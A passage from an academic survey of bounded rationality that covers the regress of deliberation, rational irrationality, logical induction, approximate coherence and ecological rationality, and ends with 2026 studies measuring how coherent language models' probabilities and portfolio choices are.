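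Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the idea of an optimal way to decide is consistent despite the regress. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a second amount, which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule and can see the number, but doesn't know what the second amount is. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both $0 and $200 as possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

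The agent now has more than two options, because it can also try to find out whether the number is prime. It may be unsure how long this would take, or whether its calculator can do it. It could resolve that uncertainty by buying a book of algorithms, but it may be unsure how useful the book would be. Each new option adds uncertainty, which in turn adds more options. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, where the model already includes every option for resolving the agent's uncertainty and all the agent's uncertainty about those options.

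Including every finite level is not enough in general, because the agent might have a procedure that does a computation from level one, then one from level two, and so on for as long as it continues. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so the model omits it. Lipman continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point. He has to assume a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, because without one there would always be more possible computations than the model could cover.

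The person building the model, not the agent, goes through this sequence and then assumes that the agent takes whichever option it thinks is best, which may be to stop thinking and act. Lipman's proof shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't provide a standard of good performance, because the agent's view of its options may be badly mistaken. Thorstad also doubts that a problem with infinitely many levels has much to do with the problems finite agents face. He reports a less encouraging result by Philippe Mongin, whose version of the regress has a solution only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the state of the world.

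Bounded optimality avoids the regress differently. The agent doesn't choose its own program, so it never has to decide how to choose one. If the program spends time considering how long to think, V already reflects that time. But a designer looking for a good program has to decide how long to search, and so faces the same regress.

### When good deliberation leads to a bad act

Thorstad pairs the regress with a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Suppose the traveller finds an excellent room for $100 with a generous rewards programme. It is six miles from the conference, so she turns it down and later books a barely acceptable room at the top of her price range. Satisficing may have been the best way for her to choose a hotel, but it led her to book a worse room. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking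 takes more effort than it is worth. Thorstad wants to avoid this conclusion because it sounds like a contradiction.

One solution, which he calls the way of indirection, is to judge whether an act is rational by the deliberation that produced it. Simon took this view in 1976, when he called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the traveller's booking is rational because satisficing was a rational way to choose it.

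Thorstad objects that this view hides mistakes we want to recognise. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They take longer over this puzzle than over a version without the trap and feel less sure of their answers, which suggests that they notice the risk of error. They don't check, but nobody can check every quick answer, and people who follow a sensible policy for when to check will still miss some errors. If the policy is rational, and any belief formed by following it is rational too, then it is rational to believe that the ball costs 10 cents. Thorstad finds this hard to accept, as would most people who have just seen the right answer.

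Slote instead weakens the standard for acts. On this view, the traveller's room was good enough, so booking it was rational. Thorstad points out that when people learn of such mistakes, they often take back their choices instead of defending them as good enough. Weakening the standard doesn't stop the regress either. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. But a satisficing agent must still set its aspiration level and decide the order in which to consider options, which can take as much thought as any other decision.

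Thorstad's own solution is to judge acts and deliberation separately, each by whether it is the best available. The time and effort that thinking takes affect which way of choosing a hotel is best, but not which hotel is best. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally but acted irrationally, and these judgements don't conflict because they are about different things. He adds that theorists of bounded rationality should study deliberation at least as closely as acts.

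He deals with the regress in the same way. An agent faces separate problems, such as what to do, how to think about it, and when to stop thinking. Each has its own best answer, and the agent doesn't need one solution that covers them all. People probably face only the first few of these problems, because nobody can deliberate about deliberation twelve levels up. They may solve even those without much calculation, for example by checking an answer when it feels wrong.

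This fits the distinction between a suboptimal decision and a decision worse than the best program would have made. A contestant who follows the best program for a human brain and skips 82,717 is in the same position as the traveller. The main objection to Thorstad's solution is that it weakens the word "irrational". We usually call someone irrational to suggest that they should have reasoned differently, but on his view an agent can act irrationally after reasoning as well as it could. Someone who thinks rationality should guide an agent from its own perspective will prefer Simon's usage. The two sides can still agree on every fact about the traveller, including which room was better and how she should search next time.

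### Learning to do well in the long run

Bounded optimality requires a list of possible environments and their probabilities. Some researchers have looked for standards that don't need such a list. These standards require only that the agent learn from experience whatever its computing power allows.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a standard of this kind for credences in mathematical statements. The agent gives each statement a credence and revises it day by day as a separate process proves more theorems. We can treat the credences as prices. If the agent's credence in a statement is 0.4, a trader can buy or sell for 40p a ticket worth £1 if the statement is true. The agent meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

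This resembles a Dutch book argument, except that the opponent also has limited computing power. A trader who could factor any number instantly might win a fortune from the agent, but that wouldn't count against the agent. Suppose the agent kept giving credence 0.6 to the statement that the next binary digit of π is 1. If about half the digits are 1, a trader could make an unlimited profit by selling it tickets. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the agent's credences must therefore approach 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow to use.

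Oesterheld and colleagues developed a similar standard for choices. They consider an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. According to ideal decision theory, the agent should take the digit if it is 1 and the sure 0.6 if it is 0, but an agent that can't compute the digit can't use this advice. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational, and Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that explains why.

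The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, which is always between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a given time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions.

The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If *e*ₜ is its estimate for decision *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward it gets, then

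(1/*T*) × Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over the first *T* decisions,

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as *T* grows.

The second condition applies when a hypothesis infinitely often promises a higher reward than the agent estimates. The agent must then keep testing the hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promised rewards by a total that grows without limit.

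Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid ever overestimating by always taking the worst option and expecting no reward. If it instead always expected a reward of 1, it would never have to test a hypothesis, because none could predict a higher reward.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount, which varies, and a bet on a digit of π, with the digits growing more distant. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always met, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ones it bets on while testing this hypothesis will average 0.5, which is more than the hypothesis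 promises. The agent's estimates must therefore also approach or exceed 0.5.

Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn on average at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure amount. It can do this only by almost always taking the sure amount when that is more than 0.5, and the digit when the sure amount is less. If it repeatedly faces bets like the original one, it will learn to take the 0.6. All this assumes that an agent with its computing power can't predict the digits, which nobody has proved.

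Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions. If one option always guarantees a given reward, such an agent learns to earn at least that much. It will therefore avoid Dutch books in the long run and learn to take the sure 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The conditions are less informative about games, because two such agents playing each other can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, this permits both cooperation and mutual defection.

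The standard also doesn't specify how an agent should use its resources on a particular problem. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours on a given computer to solve any given problem approximately "cannot exist". This is compatible with bounded optimality. A given machine does have a best program for a given range of problems, but the definition doesn't identify that program, and for a single problem the best program just outputs a stored answer.

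Long-run standards also guarantee nothing about any particular decision. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a rational agent must learn to treat distant digits of π as even bets, but needn't do so from the start. Both of their conditions describe what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, so an agent could choose as badly as possible in its first billion decisions and still meet them if it did well enough afterwards. Logical induction has the same limitation. A person who makes 100 decisions a day for 80 years makes about 3 million, so neither standard would rule out a lifetime of terrible choices.

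## Should a finite agent try to approximate the ideal?

Some philosophers think that ideal norms apply even to agents that can't meet them. On this view, everybody ought to have coherent credences, even though nobody does. Others think that an agent's limits change what it ought to believe and do. Philosophers also disagree about what an agent should do in practice, because an agent that accepts the ideal as its standard won't necessarily do better by moving closer to it.

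### Norms that nobody can meet

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends studying norms of belief that no human can satisfy, such as logical omniscience. She holds that these norms apply to real people, who all break them. One objection is that the norms are then pointless, because a careful scientist and a conspiracy theorist both break them.

Carr's answer starts from the meaning of "ought". What someone ought to do depends on a ranking of the possibilities and on which facts we hold fixed. In her example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they use the same ranking, but the second holds fixed that she will be late.

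Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal judgements about belief use the same ranking, but non-ideal judgements hold some of the believer's limits fixed. If we hold fixed that you can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds, you ought to be unsure of its factors; otherwise, you ought to be certain that they are 181 and 457. We can also tell the scientist from the conspiracy theorist by holding fixed only the limits they share.

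Carr still gives ideal judgements a special place because she thinks nothing settles which cognitive limits we should hold fixed. We tend to excuse people for having slow minds and small memories, but not for overestimating how well they drive or always taking their own side in a quarrel, although these are cognitive limits too. She argues that any line we draw between the two groups is arbitrary. Ideal judgements don't need such a line because they hold none of these limits fixed.

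Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that theories like Carr's, and the one in Smithies's *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015), leave out an important part of rationality. Everyone agrees that physical limits affect what it is rational to do. Walking from Oxford to London may be irrational even for someone who could manage it, because the walk uses time and energy she needs for other things. Thorstad sees no reason to treat thinking differently. He leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on the agent's limits, though his argument allows for an ideal kind as well.

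He also proposes drawing Carr's line by holding fixed a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. The capacity of her working memory is part of her architecture, but the beliefs it currently contains are not. Overconfidence isn't part of it either, because somebody with the same architecture could have reached a more accurate belief from the same evidence.

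This proposal sorts Carr's examples well, but some skills are hard to classify. Someone who has never learned the method of loci can't use it to memorise a list today, although nothing in her architecture prevents her from learning it. Thorstad doesn't claim that his line is perfectly sharp. He compares it to the line between ignorance that is a person's fault and ignorance that isn't, which most philosophers accept without agreeing on where it falls.

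### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Thorstad wants a kind of assessment in which "ought" implies "can", so that an agent is never required to do something it can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with a ten-ton truck that has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say she ought to. She ought to do something she can do, such as phone for help. If the same principle holds for beliefs, nobody is required to be logically omniscient.

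Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that the principle fails for beliefs. Suppose a mother sees overwhelming evidence that her son committed a crime, but can't bring herself to believe it. Her evidence still seems to justify believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that a teacher can set a standard for an A that most students can't reach.

The encyclopedia calls the example of the teacher weaker, because a standard that no student could meet, such as requiring a proof that 0 = 1, would be unreasonable. Logical omniscience is also a standard that nobody could meet, whereas other people could believe that the son is guilty.

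Carr discusses people with a delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to somebody else. They can't give the belief up, yet they seem clearly irrational. But she notes that in another sense they can believe the truth, since they have every concept they need for it. The word "can" is very flexible. Carr says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and a few years of stretching would be enough, but also that she can't, because she would fall on her face if she tried now.

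The principle therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because we first have to decide which abilities "can" refers to. It helps to separate evaluation from advice, because only a norm that gives advice has to respect what the agent can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes a similar distinction using arithmetic. The same axioms determine the right answers for children and adults, but a good teacher gives them different lessons. Similarly, "181 and 457" is the best answer even for a contestant who can't find it, but "skip it if you have no answer after nine seconds" is better advice.

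### The case for becoming more coherent

People who defend ideal norms often say that real agents should try to approximate them, and that better reasoners come closer. These claims require a way to measure closeness. Staffel (2015) notes in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that the standard theory only distinguishes credences that obey the probability rules from credences that don't, so it gives no way to rank two people who both break them. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel later proposed measuring incoherence by the distance between an agent's credences and the closest coherent ones.

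Suppose you have credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. As in the earlier Dutch book, you would buy a £1 ticket on each, spend £1.20 in total, collect £1, and lose 20p. If you lower both credences to 0.55, the tickets cost £1.10 and you lose only 10p.

Your credences also become more accurate. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one) and adding the results. If your credences in a claim and its negation are both 0.6, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the claim is true.

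| Credence in the claim and in its negation | Certain loss | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20p | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 10p | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Staffel's general result is that incoherent credences can always be improved like this. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises it: there is "some way of nudging them toward coherence" that is certain to make them more accurate and to reduce the agent's exposure to Dutch books. (Konek accepts the general strategy but argues that it needs a small change.)

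The result depends on how we measure accuracy and incoherence, and it guarantees a benefit only for some changes. Suppose you keep your credence of 0.6 in the claim and lower your credence in its negation to 0.4. You become coherent and no longer face a certain loss. Your inaccuracy falls if the claim is true, but if it is false, your inaccuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Lowering both credences to 0.5 would reduce your inaccuracy in either case.

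Working out which changes are safe can also be intractable. A set of statements can all be true together exactly when it is coherent to have credence 1 in each of them. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard as checking truth-functional consistency, which is NP-hard. An agent with many logically connected beliefs may be unable to find out how far it is from the ideal, let alone which changes would bring it closer.

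The result also doesn't imply that a coherent person is more accurate than an incoherent one. Someone with credence 0.99 in a false claim and 0.01 in its negation is coherent, but has an inaccuracy of about 1.96. Someone with credence 0.6 in each would be incoherent but much more accurate. De Bona and Staffel's argument gives an agent a reason to improve its own credences, but it is a poor guide to which of two people to trust.

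### When a partial correction makes things worse

Even a change that is certain to improve accuracy can lead to a worse decision. Suppose you have credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, while your evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for the claim. Somebody offers you a ticket for 58p that pays £1 if the claim is true. With credence 0.6 you would buy it, and on your evidence it is worth 70p. If you first lower both credences to 0.55, you turn it down and miss an expected gain of 12p.

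Economists study a more general version of this problem in the theory of second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy can't satisfy one of the conditions for an optimum, satisfying more of the others may make the outcome worse.

The same can happen inside a single agent. Suppose a gamble costs 30 and pays 100 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so an agent should decline it. The table shows what the agent does if it starts with two false beliefs, that the probability is 0.4 and that the prize is 50.

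| Beliefs corrected | Probability | Prize | Apparent value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 50 | −10 | Decline |
| Prize only | 0.4 | 100 | +10 | Accept |
| Probability only | 0.2 | 50 | −20 | Decline |
| Both | 0.2 | 100 | −10 | Decline |

With both errors, the agent makes the right choice. If we correct only its belief about the prize, it accepts the gamble and loses 10 on average. De Bona and Staffel's result doesn't rule this out, because the agent's beliefs can be perfectly coherent with each other at every stage, even when some are false.

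The example shows that a partial correction can do harm, but not that it usually does. If an agent's errors are unrelated, removing one normally helps, because fewer errors remain. The risk is greatest when errors regularly cancel out. For example, someone whose watch is ten minutes fast might always leave home ten minutes late by that watch. She arrives on time, but if a friend corrects the watch and she keeps her habit, she will be ten minutes late. An agent that has learned by trial and error may have many habits like this, because it keeps whatever combination works, even if each part is wrong.

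Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that updating on evidence by the standard Bayesian method can also make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on what it observes. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.5 that a flu test will be positive, 0.3 that it will be positive and the patient has flu, and 0.3 that it will be positive and the patient doesn't. The last two should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 0.6. Her credences about a negative result are coherent, with 0.5 overall, made up of 0.25 with flu and 0.25 without.

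To update, she divides by her credence in the result she sees. If the test is positive, her credence is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 that the patient has flu and also 0.6 that the patient doesn't, and her certain loss on £1 tickets rises from 10p to 20p. If the test is negative, both credences are 0.5 and she is coherent. Two equally careful doctors could start with these credences and end up at different distances from the ideal because their patients got different results. Babic concludes that comparing agents by their incoherence makes their rationality depend too much on luck. The doctor could avoid this by correcting her credences before she sees the result, but only if she notices the inconsistency.

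These examples also weaken a popular comparison between ideal agents and frictionless physics. Physicists often begin with a model that leaves out friction and add it later, and someone who studies ideal agents might hope to do the same with limits on memory and time. Reducing the friction on a sledge brings its motion closer to what the frictionless model predicts. But correcting one of an agent's two errors can make it choose less like an ideal agent than before.

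The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that physicists treat the frictionless model as a first step and replace it with a more accurate one, while many philosophers treat ideal norms as final. Carr accepts this difference. She thinks ideal norms are the genuine norms, not approximations of them, and warns that moving closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to her, argues that anyone who wants robust norms must check that results about ideal agents also hold in other settings. In the gamble, for example, the advice "correct your false beliefs" is harmless if an agent can correct all of them but risky if it can correct only some.

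An agent that can check only a few of its beliefs should choose which ones by how much checking them is likely to affect its decisions, not by how much closer it would bring the agent to the ideal. In the gamble, the decision depends on the two beliefs only through their product, so it makes sense to check both or neither.

### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer, whose fielder example was discussed earlier, rejects the ideal as a norm for real people. He judges a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. Under one of his rules, someone who recognises only one of the two players in a tennis match predicts that this player will win. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gigerenzer found that people who knew something about tennis but were not experts could use this rule to pick the winner in about 70 per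 cent of Wimbledon matches.

The rule is no help to someone who recognises both players or neither, and it fails if the famous player gets injured during the match. Someone who watches for such exceptions saves less effort. Thorstad accepts that every well-known rule of this kind works badly in some conditions. He argues that a rule's failure in a laboratory isn't enough to show that people are irrational to use it, because it may still work in the conditions where they normally use it.

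Simple rules save effort, and they can also be more accurate than complex ones. Suppose a café averages 52 customers on dry days and 48 on wet days, with a standard deviation of 10 for each kind of day. The owner doesn't know these averages and wants to estimate them from records of four dry days and four wet days.

If she averages the dry days and the wet days separately, her estimates will be right on average, but each uses only four days, so its expected squared error is 10²/4 = 25. If she ignores the weather and averages all eight days together, her estimate will be 50 on average, which is 2 too low for dry days and 2 too high for wet days. This consistent error, called bias, adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error. But an average of eight days varies less from sample to sample, so the error from that variation, called variance, is only 10²/8 = 12.5, and the total is 16.5. The owner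 therefore makes better estimates by ignoring relevant information that she already has.

With more data, the complex rule is more accurate. After 50 days of each kind, separate averages have an expected squared error of 2, while the single average has an expected squared error of 4 + 1 = 5.

Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton concluded from this trade-off that a mind can be better off with biased, specialised rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the calculation depends on measuring error by its square. If every miss is equally bad, however large, bias and variance no longer add up in this way. The argument therefore needs a claim about which errors matter to the agent, as well as a claim about the agent's environment.

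The café example does not show that an ideal agent would gain by ignoring the weather, because an ideal agent would also use what it knew about other cafés. Suppose it knows that differences between dry and wet days across cafés follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4, and knows little about how busy this café is. After four days of each kind, it would attribute most of the recorded difference to chance and estimate the true difference as only about 24 per cent of it. Its expected squared error would be about 15.5, lower than with either of the owner's rules. After 50 days of each, it would estimate the true difference as 80 per cent of the recorded one, and its expected squared error would be 1.8.

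The method that loses to the simple rule is therefore a poor approximation of the ideal. It uses all the records, as an ideal agent would, but leaves out the background knowledge an ideal agent would use to judge how far to trust them. Bayesian statisticians deliberately add this kind of bias through the probabilities they start with.

But coherence alone would not give the owner the right background knowledge. Suppose she is perfectly coherent but believes that the difference between dry and wet days has a standard deviation of 40. She would then keep about 97 per cent of the difference in her eight days of records, and her expected squared error would be about 24.3, which is worse than if she ignored the weather. Gigerenzer is right that how well a method works depends on how well it suits the environment, and this is true of ideal reasoning too.

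A finite agent can also get results closer to the ideal by using a method that resembles the ideal less. Thorstad makes this point about people who decide from a single sample, which is about as far as possible from searching most of their memory before each decision. When acting is quick, using one sample can still produce the most correct choices per hour.

### When it is unclear what the ideal is

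All these comparisons assume that there is an ideal to approach. Millgram (2019) doubts this in *Bounded Agency*. He argues that almost nobody's preferences are orderly enough to define a utility function, so "maximise your expected utility" has no definite meaning for most people. On this view, most people have no ideal calculation for simple rules to replace.

The professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent. B ranks first if he reverses the first preference, C if he reverses the second, and A if he reverses the third. All three rankings are equally close to his present preferences, so telling him to adopt the nearest coherent ranking doesn't help him choose a contract.

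Millgram makes a similar argument about agency, which he understands as the ability to carry on with a task despite disturbances and good reasons to stop. Different kinds of agent manage this in different environments. Someone who lives by plans does well in a stable society but not in a failed state, where plans keep collapsing. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can adapt when old goals stop making sense, but may become addicted to heroin. An ideal agent would have to carry on with its task in every environment, so it would sometimes have to change from one kind of agent to another. Millgram asks what would then keep it committed to the task if, for example, it had pursued the task because of its goals but was no longer driven by goals. He concludes that we don't understand what an ideal agent would be, and should study the limited kinds of agent on their own terms.

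This argument works better against some ideals than others. It gives us a reason to doubt that every agent has a single best set of preferences to aim for, but no reason to doubt that 82,717 has a correct factorization, or that it is a mistake to have credence 0.6 in both a statement and its negation.

Even when we know what an ideal agent would do, it can be unclear which of two imperfect agents resembles it more. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she orders the Xi'an noodles. This looks irrational, because an extra option that she rejects shouldn't change how she ranks the other two.

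Aronowitz compares two explanations. In one, the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can only consult them through unreliable samples. Seeing a similar but worse dish gives her a hint that she likes Xi'an noodles more than she thought. In the other, she has no hidden ranking, and her preferences are just her tendencies to produce certain samples. The two models use the same mathematics and predict the same orders, but the first diner sometimes fails to choose by her preferences, while the second has inconsistent preferences that she always follows. An ideal agent would have consistent preferences and always choose by them, and Aronowitz sees no obvious way to weigh one of these virtues against the other.

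She thinks that theories of approximate rationality go wrong when they use the ideal model to settle questions about how a mind works internally. The arguments for the ideal concern what an agent does in each situation, so we can't use them to locate preferences in a real mind. She also warns against favouring whichever model makes people look more rational, since how rational people are is often in dispute. Brain scans may not settle the matter either, unless someone first specifies what would count as a preference in the brain.

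Her problem affects claims about which parts of an agent are rational, but not comparisons of what agents achieve. The two diners order the same meals in every restaurant, so they do equally well by any standard based on results, including bounded optimality.

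## How far current language models depart from the ideal

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions without letting it see its earlier answers, which they can't do with a person. In 2026, several researchers used this method to measure how coherent models' probabilities and choices are.

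### Probabilities that should agree

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint from October, tested whether models' probabilities fit together. In one of his problems, a model reads what three sources report about whether a textile plant will close. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. On the information given, the Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant closes must therefore be

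0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model could get all of these numbers wrong and still be coherent, as long as its answers fit the formula. Potash asked each model for each number separately, then compared its direct answer with the sum that its other answers implied. Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. Each problem takes many prompts, so the main comparison covers only 90 problems.

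Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A gap of 0.37 separates 50 from 59 per cent, or 10 from 14 per cent. A gap of 0.08 separates 50 from 52 per cent.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent gap (log-odds, 95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
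| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is the gap that remains after Potash removed the effect of wording. He posed each of 60 problems in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". If the gap on one problem is +0.3, 0 and −0.3 in the three wordings, the model's answers are unstable but have no consistent error. If the gap is +0.3 every time, the model contradicts itself under every wording. Averaging over three wordings removes only part of the noise, so Potash estimated the rest and subtracted it.

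GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from wording, so averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini. DeepSeek is almost exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent gaps vary from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them. These estimates come from only 57 problems, and the intervals are wide. Opus's 0.00, for example, doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

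Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly inevitable, because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. A large gap can therefore indicate an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one. Which estimate to trust depends on the model. When the gap was large, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini, but only 28 per cent for Haiku.

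### Choices between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested choices instead of probabilities. They described two portfolios to each of twelve models by expected return and standard deviation, and required the model to reply with a single token, A or B. None of the models reasoned before answering, and some, such as GPT-4o, are more than two years old.

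Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. The models' rankings were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that ranked P above Q and Q above R nearly always ranked P above R. The paper's text gives transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, but its table also lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, which means its rankings were intransitive in about one case in seven.

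The models did much worse when both labels referred to the same portfolio. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest, with a split of about 58 to 42, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 put almost all the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless here, because the model gets the same portfolio either way.

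The order of the portfolios matters more when they differ slightly. Suppose a model prefers P to Q by 0.5 in log-odds, but whichever portfolio comes first gets a bonus of 1. The model then chooses P 82 per cent of the time when P comes first, but only 38 per cent of the time when Q does. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence which portfolio the model chooses.

Buchanan and Foster removed this bonus by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference, which here is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. They calculated the transitivity scores after this correction, so a user who asks each question only once may get less consistent choices.

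They also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different requirement from the independence axiom. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than the first two shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B), where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds change by a factor of three. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and less often which one it preferred.

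These scores are a poor way to rank models, because a model that always chose at random would score a perfect 1 for both independence and equal treatment of identical options. Llama 3.1 (8B) scores best on both tests but responds least to differences in return. An extra percentage point of expected return changes its log-odds by only 0.039, compared with 1.482 for Gemma 4. The third portfolio shifts Llama's preference by the equivalent of roughly 4 percentage points of return and Gemma's by roughly 2, which reverses their order.

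All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. By the paper's estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would favour a portfolio with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 over one with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, while Ministral 3 (8B) would favour the second. This difference isn't a departure from the ideal, since ideal agents can have different attitudes to risk.

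### When models reason before choosing

Many recent models can generate reasoning before they answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they reasoned first.

Most of the paper's detailed tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model. With reasoning switched on, it switched from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It also used the stated probabilities with little distortion, but three oddities remained.

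The model strongly preferred known odds. When offered an even chance of winning or a bet of the same size with unknown odds, it usually took the even chance. A single choice like this is compatible with expected utility theory. But an agent might prefer a known 50 per cent chance to a bet that a ball drawn from an unknown mix of red and black is red, and also to a bet that it is black. No coherent credences explain both preferences, because the agent would need a credence below 0.5 in each colour, and the two must sum to 1.

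The model also named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of what people usually do. A trader could use an agent that acted on such prices as a money pump, for example by repeatedly buying a mug from it for £8 and selling it back for £10. People who ask for more than they would pay miss some good trades, but they can't be exploited this way.

The third oddity was that the model required less compensation for longer delays. Suppose it chooses $100 now over $110 in a month, but chooses $110 in a year over $100 now. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers receiving $110 in a year to receiving it in a month. The larger Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern, although short delays had little effect on its choices.

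When Tak and colleagues also told the model to act as if it were afraid, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. An agent that refuses every gamble can be perfectly coherent, so a test of coherence alone would miss most of the prompt's effect.

### More complete tests and graded measures

Most tests check only the requirements the researcher has chosen, so a model can pass them while violating others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using theorems that state exactly when a set of answers fits some coherent agent. Bruno de Finetti proved, for example, that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees a profit at those odds. A computer can therefore search for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per pound staked. For credences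 of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, this profit is 10p. If the largest profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can show the probabilities to be incoherent, though the model might still contradict itself on other questions.

A model could have coherent probabilities and make consistent choices, yet not choose according to its probabilities. Andrews, who surveys earlier work and reports no new measurements, writes that tests of whether a single set of credences and a single utility function explain a model's choices "appear not to exist", at least in the form he recommends. He mentions that in related work, Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models state don't fully account for what they choose.

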